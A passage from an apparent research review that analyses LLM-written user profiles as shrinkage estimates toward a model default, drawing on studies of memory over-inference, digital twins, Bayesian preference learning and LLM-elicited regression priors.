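A model asked to describe an apartment from three facts almost has to guess, but it has less room to guess when it is given a longer record and asked to note what matters. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored about real users, who donated their data. GPT-4o compared the entries with the users' histories and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

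The 9% in the last two categories is far below MirageBench's 42%, but the scales differ, and an entry that counts as logically inferred on one could count as stereotyped on the other. Rating entries against the full history was also generous, because that history included entries ChatGPT had stored earlier, so one inference could support the next. On the five-point scale, entries averaged 4.25 against the full history and 3.4 against only the message that triggered them.

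*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found more problems when the model listed general attributes instead of single facts. Llama-3.3-70B listed lasting traits and preferences from users' conversations, and three annotators marked 1,983 of these as accepted, uncertain or rejected. An additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations were problematic, compared with those from invented ones. The annotators agreed only modestly, which suggests that people, too, differ over how much evidence a trait requires.

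GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 uncertain cases by cause. In 53.9%, the model had turned narrow evidence into a lasting trait, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 20.3% had no visible support, and in 16.1% the model had confused the task with the person. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, for example, the model attributed the letter's five years of marketing experience to the user. Over-generalising from real evidence was more than twice as common as having no visible support, whereas in MirageBench fabrication was three times as common as stereotyping. Revision corrected much of the overreach in a small test with 250 attributes. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to flag unsupported attributes and sent those back to the model, which raised acceptance from 58% to above 90%.

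### Unsupported claims can still be true

MirageBench counts a claim as an over-inference even if it matches the persona's hidden attributes. This rule is right for measuring whether a model keeps to its evidence, but it doesn't measure whether the added claim would help. The claim in Ana's profile that she likes practical examples is unsupported, but if 90% of users like them, it is 90% likely to be true.

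Evidence can also support a claim that is probably false. Suppose that 5% of users are learning French, and that learners are four times as likely as other users to request a French translation. After one such request, the probability that the user is a learner is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

The request more than triples the probability that the user is learning French, but stating this as fact would still be wrong five times out of six. A careful summariser would write that the user once asked for a French translation, or that they might be learning French.

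The line between reasonable and stereotyped claims is less firm than the categories suggest, because both go beyond what the person said and both depend on how strongly one attribute predicts another. If most software engineers lived in modern apartments, the guess about Alex's home would be sound. Similarly, a preference for short answers can justify a guess about headings when the two are correlated. MirageBench's judge had no data on such correlations and relied on common sense, though the human annotator mostly agreed with its classifications.

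The usefulness of a guess also depends on what happens if it is wrong. One ChatGPT user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Dash and colleagues report that GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since the user never said so. The guess is very probably true, would improve later music recommendations, and would do little harm if the user had been asking for a friend. An equally probable guess about someone's gender or health could do more damage if it were wrong. A profile usually states both kinds of guess as if they were facts, so the reader can't tell the guesses from the facts.

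### What happens when a profile is updated repeatedly

A guess stored in a profile can outlast the conversation that produced it. In a pilot study in *The Personalization Mirage*, 12 models each kept a profile through eight rounds of conversation, updating it after every message. The profile had separate fields for direct observations, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions. GPT-5.5 went from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. In nine of the 12 models, the number grew almost linearly, by roughly 5 to 15 attributes a round.

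The five fastest-growing profiles lost only 0.4% to 5% of their attributes from one round to the next. Kimi-K2.5 dropped 11% per round, and the two Gemini models dropped 16% to 17%. GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-8B dropped 82% and 70%, so they were largely replacing their profiles each round. The researchers did not find any model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after a round 7 message in which the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

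The pilot covered only two personas, and its instructions allowed models to remove an earlier entry only if a new message directly contradicted it, which explains much of the growth. It doesn't explain why contradicted entries stayed, though two personas may have offered few clear contradictions. The counts also include sound inferences along with unsupported ones. Even so, shrinkage normally means that each new observation reduces the weight of the prior, whereas here early guesses remained in the text at full strength as evidence accumulated.

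Stored text can also carry bias into decisions. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models with three memory designs on 3,776 decision scenarios. Implicit bias, which they define as subtle statistical prejudice, grew over time and spread between unrelated domains. Applying fairness rules as text was written to memory substantially reduced the growth, which suggests that the stored text is part of the cause.

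### Where the typical person comes from

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training rewards them for assigning high probability to the text they see, and common expressions make up most of that text. The paper's evidence is earlier work and a review of 21 simulation studies, not a training experiment. Nine of the 21 checked how much the simulated people varied, and seven of those found less variation than among real people.

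The review supports the effect better than the proposed cause. If a fraction $p_k$ of people express view $k$ and a model gives it probability $q_k$, the training loss is on average

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The training loss is lowest when the probability $q_k$ that the model gives each view equals the share $p_k$ of people who hold it. A model that learned perfectly would produce a view held by 10% of people 10% of the time, so the training objective alone doesn't suppress rare views. Imperfect learning may suppress them, because rare views offer fewer examples. The way a model's probabilities are turned into text may also suppress them. If 60% of users prefer short answers and a summariser always writes the most likely statement, it will say that every user whose record gives no evidence either way prefers short answers.

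There is stronger evidence that the later training on people's judgements reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that further training on example texts does not consistently narrow a model's output, and that some models vary too much. In earlier work that the paper reviews, however, training on preferences between answers reduced diversity. One likely reason is that annotators favour answers that were already probable under the original model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar comparison, in which training on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After the full process, the model's repeated answers to 40% to 79% of questions in a standard test all had the same meaning.

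This evidence comes from stories and answers to general questions, so extending it to profiles is an inference. It may apply more to the summariser than to the reader, because *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that later training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges texts. Narrowing also can't account for everything that models add. Reducing variation around the population mean would make people look more alike, but it wouldn't make them more cheerful or left-leaning on average. The shifts that Li and colleagues measured require a default that differs from the mean, which could come from the raters' tastes or the selection of training texts.

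## How far does a summary behave like a shrinkage estimate?

A shrinkage estimate is a weighted average of the population mean $\mu$ and the average $\bar{y}$ of one person's observations. In a written profile, the model's default takes the place of $\mu$, and the evidence in the person's history takes the place of $\bar{y}$. The default has some weight $B$ that nobody chose and that isn't stated in the text.

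Comparing a profile with a shrinkage estimate requires turning the profile into a number. One way is to give the profile to the reader and ask what answer length the person would choose. If the default is 0, the user's choices average 2, and the reader predicts 1, then the prediction gives half the weight to the default. This weight describes only the result, which the models may have reached without computing a weighted average.

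The comparison can fail if the default is wrong, if the weight on it doesn't change with the evidence, if both models pull toward it, or if text is too coarse to express small adjustments.

### When the default misses the average

Statisticians estimate $\mu$ from the people they serve, whereas a model default comes from training data and raters. Suppose the default misses $\mu$ by $\delta$ and the weight is still $B = s/(s+\tau^2)$, where $s = \sigma^2/n$ is the noise variance of the person's average. The average squared error is then

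$$(1-B)s + B^2\delta^2$$

The first term is the error with a correct centre, and the second is the cost of the miss. Using the person's own average gives an error of $s$, so shrinkage helps only if $B^2\delta^2 < Bs$, which simplifies to

$$\delta^2 < s + \tau^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of users' observed averages. Shrinkage therefore raises average error only if the default is wrong by more than one standard deviation of those averages. In the example, that standard deviation is 1.41 with four observations and 1.05 with forty.

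Some defaults don't match the people they are applied to. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, which introduces a flight-booking experiment, reports that models without specific training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. The experiment's simulated customers liked high prices as often as low ones, so this default was wrong for them, though it would suit most real travellers better.

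Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for real people in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a language model instructed to answer as one particular person. Each twin received that person's raw answers to over 500 questions rather than a written profile. Twins and humans then answered new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' average answer differed from the humans' average by 0.352 standard deviations of the human answers. Peng and colleagues point out that a sample of about ten people would estimate the average equally well. An operator who can ask twenty of its own users would therefore usually get a better common value from them than from the twins.

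A gap of 0.352 standard deviations is well within the limit for a person with one observation of the same kind. But the default may be further off, because the evidence about each person moves the twins' average toward the truth. If the default had half the weight in the twins' answers, it would be off by about 0.7 standard deviations, still within the limit. The gap on individual questions can be much larger than the average. For example, where questions had correct answers, the twins tended to answer all of them correctly, unlike the people they were imitating.

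### Does the pull weaken as evidence accumulates?

In the formula, $B$ falls toward 0 as the record grows, but nothing guarantees this in a language model. In the earlier example, keeping the weight at one half nearly triples the average error for users with forty observations, and the error never falls below 0.25 however long the record. Once a user has more than twelve observations, this fixed weight gives a larger average error than no shrinkage.

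*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn more about a user as choices accumulate. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then saw which flight the simulated user preferred. The models worked directly from these choices, without a written profile of the user. A reference program started with all preferences equally likely and updated exactly by Bayes' rule. The table shows the percentage of recommendations on new sets of flights that matched the user's choice. Guessing would give 33%.

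| Recommender | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian reference | 58 | 81 |

Most models barely improved, and running thirty rounds instead of five brought no meaningful gain. Llama 3 70B was an exception and improved more than the human participants did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

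A flat score could mean that the model gives the default a fixed weight, or that it infers nothing from the choices. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read Gemma 2 9B's beliefs about the user's preferences. In the original model, the probes found almost nothing that matched the Bayesian reference, so the model may have had no estimate of the user to shrink.

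Further training can change this. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate the Bayesian reference, its accuracy rose from 57% after one round to 76% after five. Training on the users' true choices worked less well (50% to 61%), probably because a model can learn from the reference's early mistakes how to act when it has little evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read beliefs from both trained versions, more accurately from the one trained on the Bayesian reference. Transplanting that version's beliefs into the other made the other's recommendations more Bayesian, so the beliefs affected the output.

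Tests of perception give more encouraging results for models without such training. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. They fitted each model's estimates as a weighted average of the true value and a fixed prior value. They made the evidence worse, for instance by blurring the image, and checked whether the weight on the prior rose. It often did in capable models, but the score counted only the direction of the change, so a model could pass with a change far too small or too large.

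### Two models, two pulls

A profile passes through two models, and each may pull toward its own default. If the summariser has default $m_1$ and weight $B_1$, and the reader has $m_2$ and $B_2$, the final estimate is

$$B_2m_2 + (1-B_2)\left[B_1m_1 + (1-B_1)\bar{y}\right]$$

If both weights are one half, the reader's default makes up half of the estimate, and the summariser's default and the person's own evidence make up a quarter each.

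Suppose that both defaults are correct. With four observations, two pulls of one half give an average error of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a single pull and 1 for no shrinkage. In general, applying the correct weight $B$ twice puts a total weight of $2B - B^2$ on the mean. Shrinkage does harm only when the total weight exceeds $2B$, so the second pull removes some of the benefit but never all of it. If both weights are fixed at one half, however, shrinking twice can do harm. With forty observations, it raises the error from 0.1 without shrinkage to 0.57.

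The wording of a profile can prevent the second pull toward the typical user. "Ana took the short answer three times out of four" shows how much evidence there is, so the reader can adjust for it. "Ana prefers short answers" doesn't show whether the summariser has already allowed for luck. The reader's caution is still useful if the summariser has overstated the evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French.

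Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, which are language models that simulate individual people. The twins performed about as well when a summary of about 13,000 characters replaced about 128,000 characters of raw answers, so there was no sign that summarising hurt performance by pulling the twins further toward the typical user. But the summary included calculated personality scores and percentile ranks, which leave little room for a summariser's expectations to influence the content. A summary that a model writes freely could have a different effect.

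### Repeating the pull to find the default

Repeated shrinkage can also reveal the model's default, because the end of a long chain lies close to it. In the example, each step halves the remaining distance to the default, so after twelve steps only 1/4096 of the original distance remains.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this idea with GPT-4. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, repeating this for twelve rounds in each of 100 chains. The starting age matters less with every round, while the model's expectations about lifespans influence every prediction.

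The mathematical argument assumes that, given data $d$, the model samples an estimate $h$ with probability proportional to $p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, where $p(h)$ is its prior. Alternating between sampling an estimate this way and drawing new data from $p(d \mid h)$ is then a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing from a joint distribution. In the long run, the estimates follow $p(h)$.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed what can happen when the assumption fails. In one of Zhu and Griffiths' tasks, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in a hundred. The chains ended mostly near 0 or 100, as they would if the model had a prior that most coins are completely biased. But a model without that prior can produce the same result by repeating the observed share. Given three heads in ten, it predicts thirty in a hundred.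 The next ten flips are drawn at that rate, so chance moves the share up or down. Once a sample is all heads or all tails, every later sample is the same. Such chains, when they start at three heads, end at all heads 30% of the time.

Cui and Yu therefore recommend varying the starting value, because a real prior gives the same final distribution each time. GPT-4o-mini failed this check on coin flips, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around one half from every starting value. All six models passed on life expectancy.

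Neither paper studied preferences between answers. In an adapted version of the method, a model could guess a user's preferred answer length from four choices, and a program could simulate four new choices by a user with that preference. Repeating these steps would form a chain, which would show the model's default for length if it passed the check.

### Whole claims instead of small adjustments

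A shrinkage formula can move an estimate by any amount, such as from 2 to 1 or from 2 to 1.9, but a profile usually either includes a sentence or leaves it out. "Prefers long answers" might describe someone at 0.5 or someone at 2, and the reader has to treat them alike.

At the extreme, a profile records only whether a user wants longer or shorter answers than average. Even if the reader interprets each label as well as possible, this discards about 36% of the variance in the shrinkage estimates. With four observations, average error rises from 0.5 to 0.68, which is still better than using the raw average. With forty observations, it rises from 0.09 to 0.42, which removes most of the benefit of the longer record. Finer wording, such as "slightly" or "much", helps only if the summariser uses it consistently and the reader interprets it the same way.

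Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found patterns that a simple pull toward the average cannot produce. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each of 1,144 invented personas, which were built from 26 assigned attributes rather than a real person's history. For seven of the eight models, the answers formed tighter clusters than those of 2,058 real people. Moving everyone the same fraction of the way toward one value would bring people closer together but leave the shape of the distribution unchanged.

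The models also exaggerated assigned traits. In the five models that followed the assignments most closely, personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by more than six standard deviations. Personality researchers call a difference of two standard deviations huge. The differences were this large partly because personas assigned the same level varied so little. The largest difference in the study, 13.7 standard deviations, is possible on a five-point scale only if the standard deviation within groups is about 0.3 points or less. Some clustering was also built into the design, which assigned only low, neutral and high levels. Written profiles may have a similar effect when they reduce a range of preferences to a few stock phrases.

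The personas often omitted other attributes entirely. When they introduced themselves in free text, they mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. Shrinkage would gradually reduce the influence of every weakly supported attribute, whereas the models here kept some attributes and dropped others.

### Good estimates also vary less than people

Similar profiles may look like evidence of a fault, but good shrinkage estimates are also more alike than the people they describe. With the correct weight, their variance across users is

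$$(1-B)^2(s+\tau^2) = (1-B)\tau^2$$

In the example, the true preferences have variance 1, while the estimates have variance 0.2 after one observation, 0.5 after four and 0.91 after forty. The shrunken estimates for the baseball players also varied less than the players' later averages. The highest estimate was 0.290, while the highest later average was 0.346.

The digital twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes, but this doesn't establish that they were "overly 'shrunk' towards a base model", as Peng and colleagues concluded. Predictions with the smallest possible squared error have a standard deviation equal to that of the outcomes times the correlation between the two. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged only 0.20, so to minimize squared error, the twins' answers should have varied only about a fifth as much as the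 humans'.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model without personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the humans' answers (0.252). This, too, is normal when evidence is weak. But with a correlation of 0.2 and a well-placed default, the distance to the default should be about 20% of the distance to the humans' answers, and it was about 70%. This suggests that the twins' answers moved too far from the default given the evidence. Some of the movement may have been random, or may have corrected a misplaced default in the same way for everyone.

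The personal data itself was limited evidence. A conventional prediction program using the same data reached a correlation of less than 0.29, even after training on 650 people's answers to the question it was predicting. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also found that twins can reproduce average human effects but reveal little about which people differ from the average.

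Whether low variety is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone simulating a population needs the full range of people, and good individual estimates don't provide it. Adding the missing variation at random would restore the range but double the squared error for each person. Wu and colleagues separate errors in the average from errors in the spread. They describe a number-guessing game in which a model favoured the same popular numbers as people did but chose other numbers much less often, which makes it a poor simulation even if its average is right.

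*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) can be read in the same way. It counted a simulated population as collapsed if its most common answer was over 15 percentage points more frequent than in a comparison distribution, which happened in 85% of cases. In questions about food, 96% of the simulated people gave the same answer. If their descriptions contained nothing relevant to food, the most popular answer would be the best prediction for each person, but giving it to everyone would misrepresent the group. The collapse was most severe where one answer looked like the rational choice, so the strength of the pull toward the most common answer varied with the question.

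Estimates that become more alike as information increases would be a stronger sign of a fault, because correct shrinkage makes them less alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' internal representations of personas, which moved closer together as the researchers added attributes. Prompt length didn't fully explain the effect. But distances between representations aren't differences in preference, so this result doesn't give a shrinkage weight.

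### A direct test

Measuring the weight directly requires people with long records. A researcher would set aside part of each record, such as forty choices, to measure the person's preference independently. The summariser would then write separate profiles from 1, 4, 10 and 40 of the remaining choices. A reader would turn each profile into a number by using it to predict choices on a fixed set of requests.

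For each record length, the researcher would regress the preference implied by the profile on the preference measured from the held-out choices. If the profiles behave like shrinkage estimates, the slope is

$$1-B = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

In the running example, the slope should rise from 0.2 with one choice to 0.5 with four, 0.71 with ten and 0.91 with forty. A slope that stayed at 0.5 would indicate a fixed weight, and a slope near 0 would mean that the profiles contained almost no information about the person. The held-out choices are also noisy, which lowers every slope by about 9% in this example. The researcher can correct for that, and it wouldn't hide a rise.

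The same regression can also be used to find the default. After the correction, $B$ is one minus the slope and the intercept is $B$ times the default, so dividing the intercept by $B$ gives the default. A plot of the individual points would show whether the implied preference changes smoothly or jumps between a few values that match stock descriptions.

The reader's pull toward the typical user would lower the slope too. To separate this from the summariser's pull, the researcher could also give the reader accurate profiles that follow a fixed template and state the person's estimated preference as a number. If the slope is much lower with ordinary profiles than with these, the summariser or its wording caused the difference.

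No published study appears to have run this test on written profiles. Ma and colleagues measured a comparable weight, but for lengths and durations rather than preferences. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of recorded choices, but they measured how often the model picked the right flight, which isn't enough on its own to determine the slope.

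## How much does the prior help when little is known about a person?

Nobody has directly measured how much weight a summariser gives its default, but how the benefit of summaries changes with the amount of data about a person is some evidence of where that benefit comes from. If summaries help because the summariser knows what people are generally like, they should help most for people with short records.

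### What a gain from the prior should look like

In the normal model, shrinkage with the right weight $B$ lowers average squared error from $s$ to $(1-B)s$, a gain of $Bs$ over the person's own average. Both $B$ and $s$ fall as observations accumulate, so this gain disappears quickly. Once a record is long, doubling it cuts the gain to about a quarter. The gain over using the population mean for everyone is $(1-B)\tau^2$, which rises as the record grows. In the running example, where $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the two gains are:

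| Observations | Gain over the person's own average | Gain over the population mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The middle column shows what the prior contributes, and the right-hand column shows what the person's own data contributes. So if a summary beats the raw history because of the prior, its advantage should shrink with more data. Its advantage over a reader that knows nothing about the person should grow with more data, whether or not the prior helps.

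The prior should also help typical people more. With four observations, shrinkage lowers the expected error from 1 to 0.25 for someone at the mean, but raises it to 1.25 for someone two units away.

A gain from cleaner input should grow with the amount of irrelevant text, be close to zero for a history as short as Ana's, and not depend on how typical she is. A gain from explicit reasoning should mostly disappear when the reader also reasons before answering.

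Varying only the length of the history makes these patterns hard to separate, because longer histories usually contain both more choices and more irrelevant text. In the long histories that Hayashi and Shin used, for example, very little of the text revealed the relevant preference, so the prior and the removal of noise could both help. A clean test would vary the number of choices and the amount of irrelevant text separately.

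### Profiles that keep most of the information

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the useful information in people's ratings a written profile preserves. It used six collections of ratings, four of them large. The large ones held 731,000 answers to an American opinion survey, 199,000 moral judgements, 65,000 ratings of toxicity and 37,000 judgements of hate speech. In the moral judgements, each "rater" was a value, right or duty rather than a person. The other two collections covered British political opinions and preferences between chatbot answers. The chatbot preferences are the closest to Ana's choices, but both of these collections had fewer than 10,000 ratings and gave noisy results.

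A summariser read some of a person's ratings and described the values behind them. A reader, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted the person's other ratings. Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate version of the reader for each kind of input, including one that received no personal information. They tested all versions on people who had not appeared in the training data. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the reader gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in an input is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

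$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{no personal information}} - L_{\text{with the input}}$$

For example, if a reader gives every actual rating a probability of 0.5 without the profile and 0.6 with it, the profile's usable information is $\log(0.6/0.5) \approx 0.18$.

On the four large collections, Gemini 1.5 Pro's profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the full set of ratings it wrote them from. The reader did better with the ratings themselves, though the figure could have exceeded 100% if the profiles had been easier for the reader to use.

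The comparison separates individual information from general knowledge well. The reader without personal information had already learned from thousands of ratings how people usually respond, so a profile of a typical person would have added little. The raw-ratings reader was also trained to use its input, so a summary had less advantage from being easier to use. With both advantages largely removed, summarising caused a net loss.

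The summariser's prior may still have added useful information, but less than the compression lost. The average record in each of the four large collections contained more than 40 ratings, and the summariser received about half of them on average. With that many ratings, a prior should make little difference. Sorensen and colleagues did not report how the 70% figure changes with the number of ratings and left that question to future work.

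Another of their experiments suggests how a prior might help with a short record. They replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones and assigned each person the one that best predicted their known ratings. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information on the toxicity ratings and 51% on the American survey. Eight did about as well as a separate profile for everyone. Even a few ratings might be enough to choose between two types, and the type would give some information about every other question. This resembles shrinkage toward the average of a group rather than of the whole population. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, where people may not fall into so few types.

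### What a few more choices add

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used much shorter records from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The median Chatbot Arena user had seven recorded choices.

SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, first has a language model guess why a user preferred one answer to another. It discards explanations that led the model to predict the wrong choice, and keeps the set that best predicts the user's other choices. The model turns these explanations into a short profile, called a persona, and the method adds the most informative of the user's past choices. A reader uses the persona and these choices to predict which of two new answers the user preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

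On Chatbot Arena, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reader, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional choice between 2 and 15. Five choices were enough to make the reader more accurate than it was without personal information. This increase is expected from the right-hand column of the earlier table, so it shows that the person's choices are informative but not how much the prior helps. The set of users also changed with the number of choices, because the result for 15 choices includes only people who had made at least 15.

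An estimate that weights the prior correctly should beat the common value on average, even after one observation. If SynthesizeMe needs about five observations to do so, it may give too much weight to a person's first few choices. Raj's shrinkage method for ratings had a similar weakness when people had given very few ratings.

Ryan and colleagues also tested the persona and the past choices separately. The table gives accuracy in percent for two Llama readers. The last row is for versions of these readers trained on many users' choices without indicating who made each choice.

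| Input | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Past choices | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and past choices | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| No personal information, trained on many users' choices | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

The past choices improved the larger reader's score, but the persona did not. The summariser's general knowledge of people would enter through the persona, so if that knowledge were valuable, the persona should have helped with records this short. The smaller reader scored higher with the persona on Chatbot Arena, though the difference is within the margin of error of about four points. A better prompt for writing personas, which the researchers had developed with the 70B model, raised the smaller reader's score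 to 59.2%. So a weaker reader may benefit from having the conclusions stated for it.

The last row has the highest scores by far. Training on many people's choices raised the 70B reader's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by almost 15 points, while the individual's own choices added about five. Giving the trained reader the persona and past choices too raised its accuracy only from 71.5% to 72.2%, within the margin of error. Information about what people generally prefer was therefore very useful, but the untrained reader's default supplied little of it. Part of the gain may also come from the reader becoming better at judging answers.

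The choice of test cases probably made the default look worse than it is. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs of answers on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This removed many easy cases, where almost everyone would prefer the same answer and a model's default would be right.

A check on the personas gives another reason for caution. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched such a statement. Personas from the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement about 47% of the time. The personas contained individual information, but much of their content could have applied to someone else.

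### Summaries of preferences that a model can't guess

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries in a setting where general knowledge about people should be of little use. Its benchmark contains 756 histories of conversations between an assistant and a simulated user whose preferences depend on the context. For example, one researcher wants help with classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The user reveals each preference gradually by commenting on the assistant's answers. After eight such conversations, the model receives a new request and has to infer which preference applies.

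Kim and colleagues designed these preferences so that a model couldn't infer them from common sense. Assuming the user is typical should therefore not help a summariser, so any gain from summaries must come mainly from elsewhere. Other models might still guess some of the preferences because a language model invented them, but the researchers found little sign that models did better on preferences they had generated themselves.

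Each model received either the full conversations or its own summary of each one. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most parts of the true preference and adds few wrong ones. Summaries raised the score for six of the ten models. Mistral 7B, which had the lowest score with full conversations, gained the most (28.6 to 41.8). Qwen2.5 72B rose from 37.9 to 44.5 and GPT-4o from 43.0 to 45.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, fell from 55.8 to 53.3, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 49.3 to 48.0. These models are now old, but the result shows that summaries can help a weak model a lot even when a prior about people can't.

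Summaries may have helped partly by removing irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the conversations became longer, and Mistral's score rose to 52.5 when it was given only the conversations that shared the new request's context. However, the gains came mostly from finding more of the true preference, not from leaving out irrelevant ones. The summaries seem to have helped models work out what the user wanted in each conversation more than choose the right conversation. This fits the explicit-reasoning explanation. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already reasoned before answering, gained nothing, which also fits, but o3-mini also reasons and gained slightly. Summaries helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet too when the task was to write an answer that satisfied the preference.

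The benchmark also shows that a prior can make answers worse. Kim and colleagues examined 50 poor answers by Llama 3.1 405B and found that half relied on the wording of the request or on common sense instead of the earlier conversations. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 10%.

### Measuring a model's prior in small-sample regression

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, measured a prior more directly, though not for preferences. They described a prediction problem to a language model, such as predicting New York house prices from eight features, but showed it no data. The model gave its best guess for each regression coefficient, which is how much the prediction changes when one feature increases by a fixed amount and the others stay the same. It also gave its uncertainty about each guess.

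Zou and Liu then used Bayes' rule to combine these guesses with a small number of actual cases. They compared the results with those from conventional priors, which pull every coefficient toward zero. Some of these were empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the strength of that pull from the cases. The table shows the average prediction error over 100 random samples of each size. "Conventional" is the best of three conventional priors. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, except for the New York data, where it was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

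| Problem | Conventional, 20 cases | Model's prior, 20 cases | Conventional, 50 cases | Model's prior, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house prices | 1.074 | 1.011 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Progression of diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 1.673 | 1.898 |

On the New York data, the model's prior helped less as the number of cases grew, as expected. It reduced error by 5.8% with 20 cases, 3.4% with 35 and 2.2% with 50, and no longer helped by 100. All the sales took place after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised them, although it could have learned what usually makes a house expensive. On the partly simulated California data, the prior helped only with 20 cases.

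On the real California data, the version of empirical Bayes that estimates a separate strength of pull for each coefficient had a lower average error than the model's prior at every sample size. Most of this advantage came from a few extreme houses. With 20 training cases, the model's prior was slightly better for houses within the range of those cases (an error of 0.686 against 0.722).

Zou and Liu also took 18 problems from public collections, using a fixed rule to avoid choosing favourable ones. With 20 cases, the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly beat the best conventional method on six problems, reducing error by between 1.7% and 7.4%. It came close on eight and did worse on four, where the differences were larger, with error rising by between 8.8% and 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets with misleading descriptions.

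Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. The errors were nearly the same across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. If the same is true of preferences, combining several profiles of a person would remove random differences but leave the error in the default. Using different companies' models as summariser and reader might not help much either.

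The models' stated uncertainty was also a poor guide to how much to trust their guesses. Their 95% ranges contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. Zou and Liu therefore tried using the data to estimate how much weight to give the guesses. In a test where the guesses were wrong because the true coefficients were random, this cut the harm from the guesses to about a quarter of what it had been.

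### What house prices can tell us about preferences

A preference can be a regression coefficient. In the model of yogurt purchases, for example, one coefficient describes how strongly a shopper responds to price, and Ana's taste for short answers could be the coefficient on length in a model of her choices. The mathematics is then the same. Zou and Liu show that, in a simple case, a prior with variance $\tau^2$ whose centre misses the true value by $\delta$ does at least as well as the data alone if

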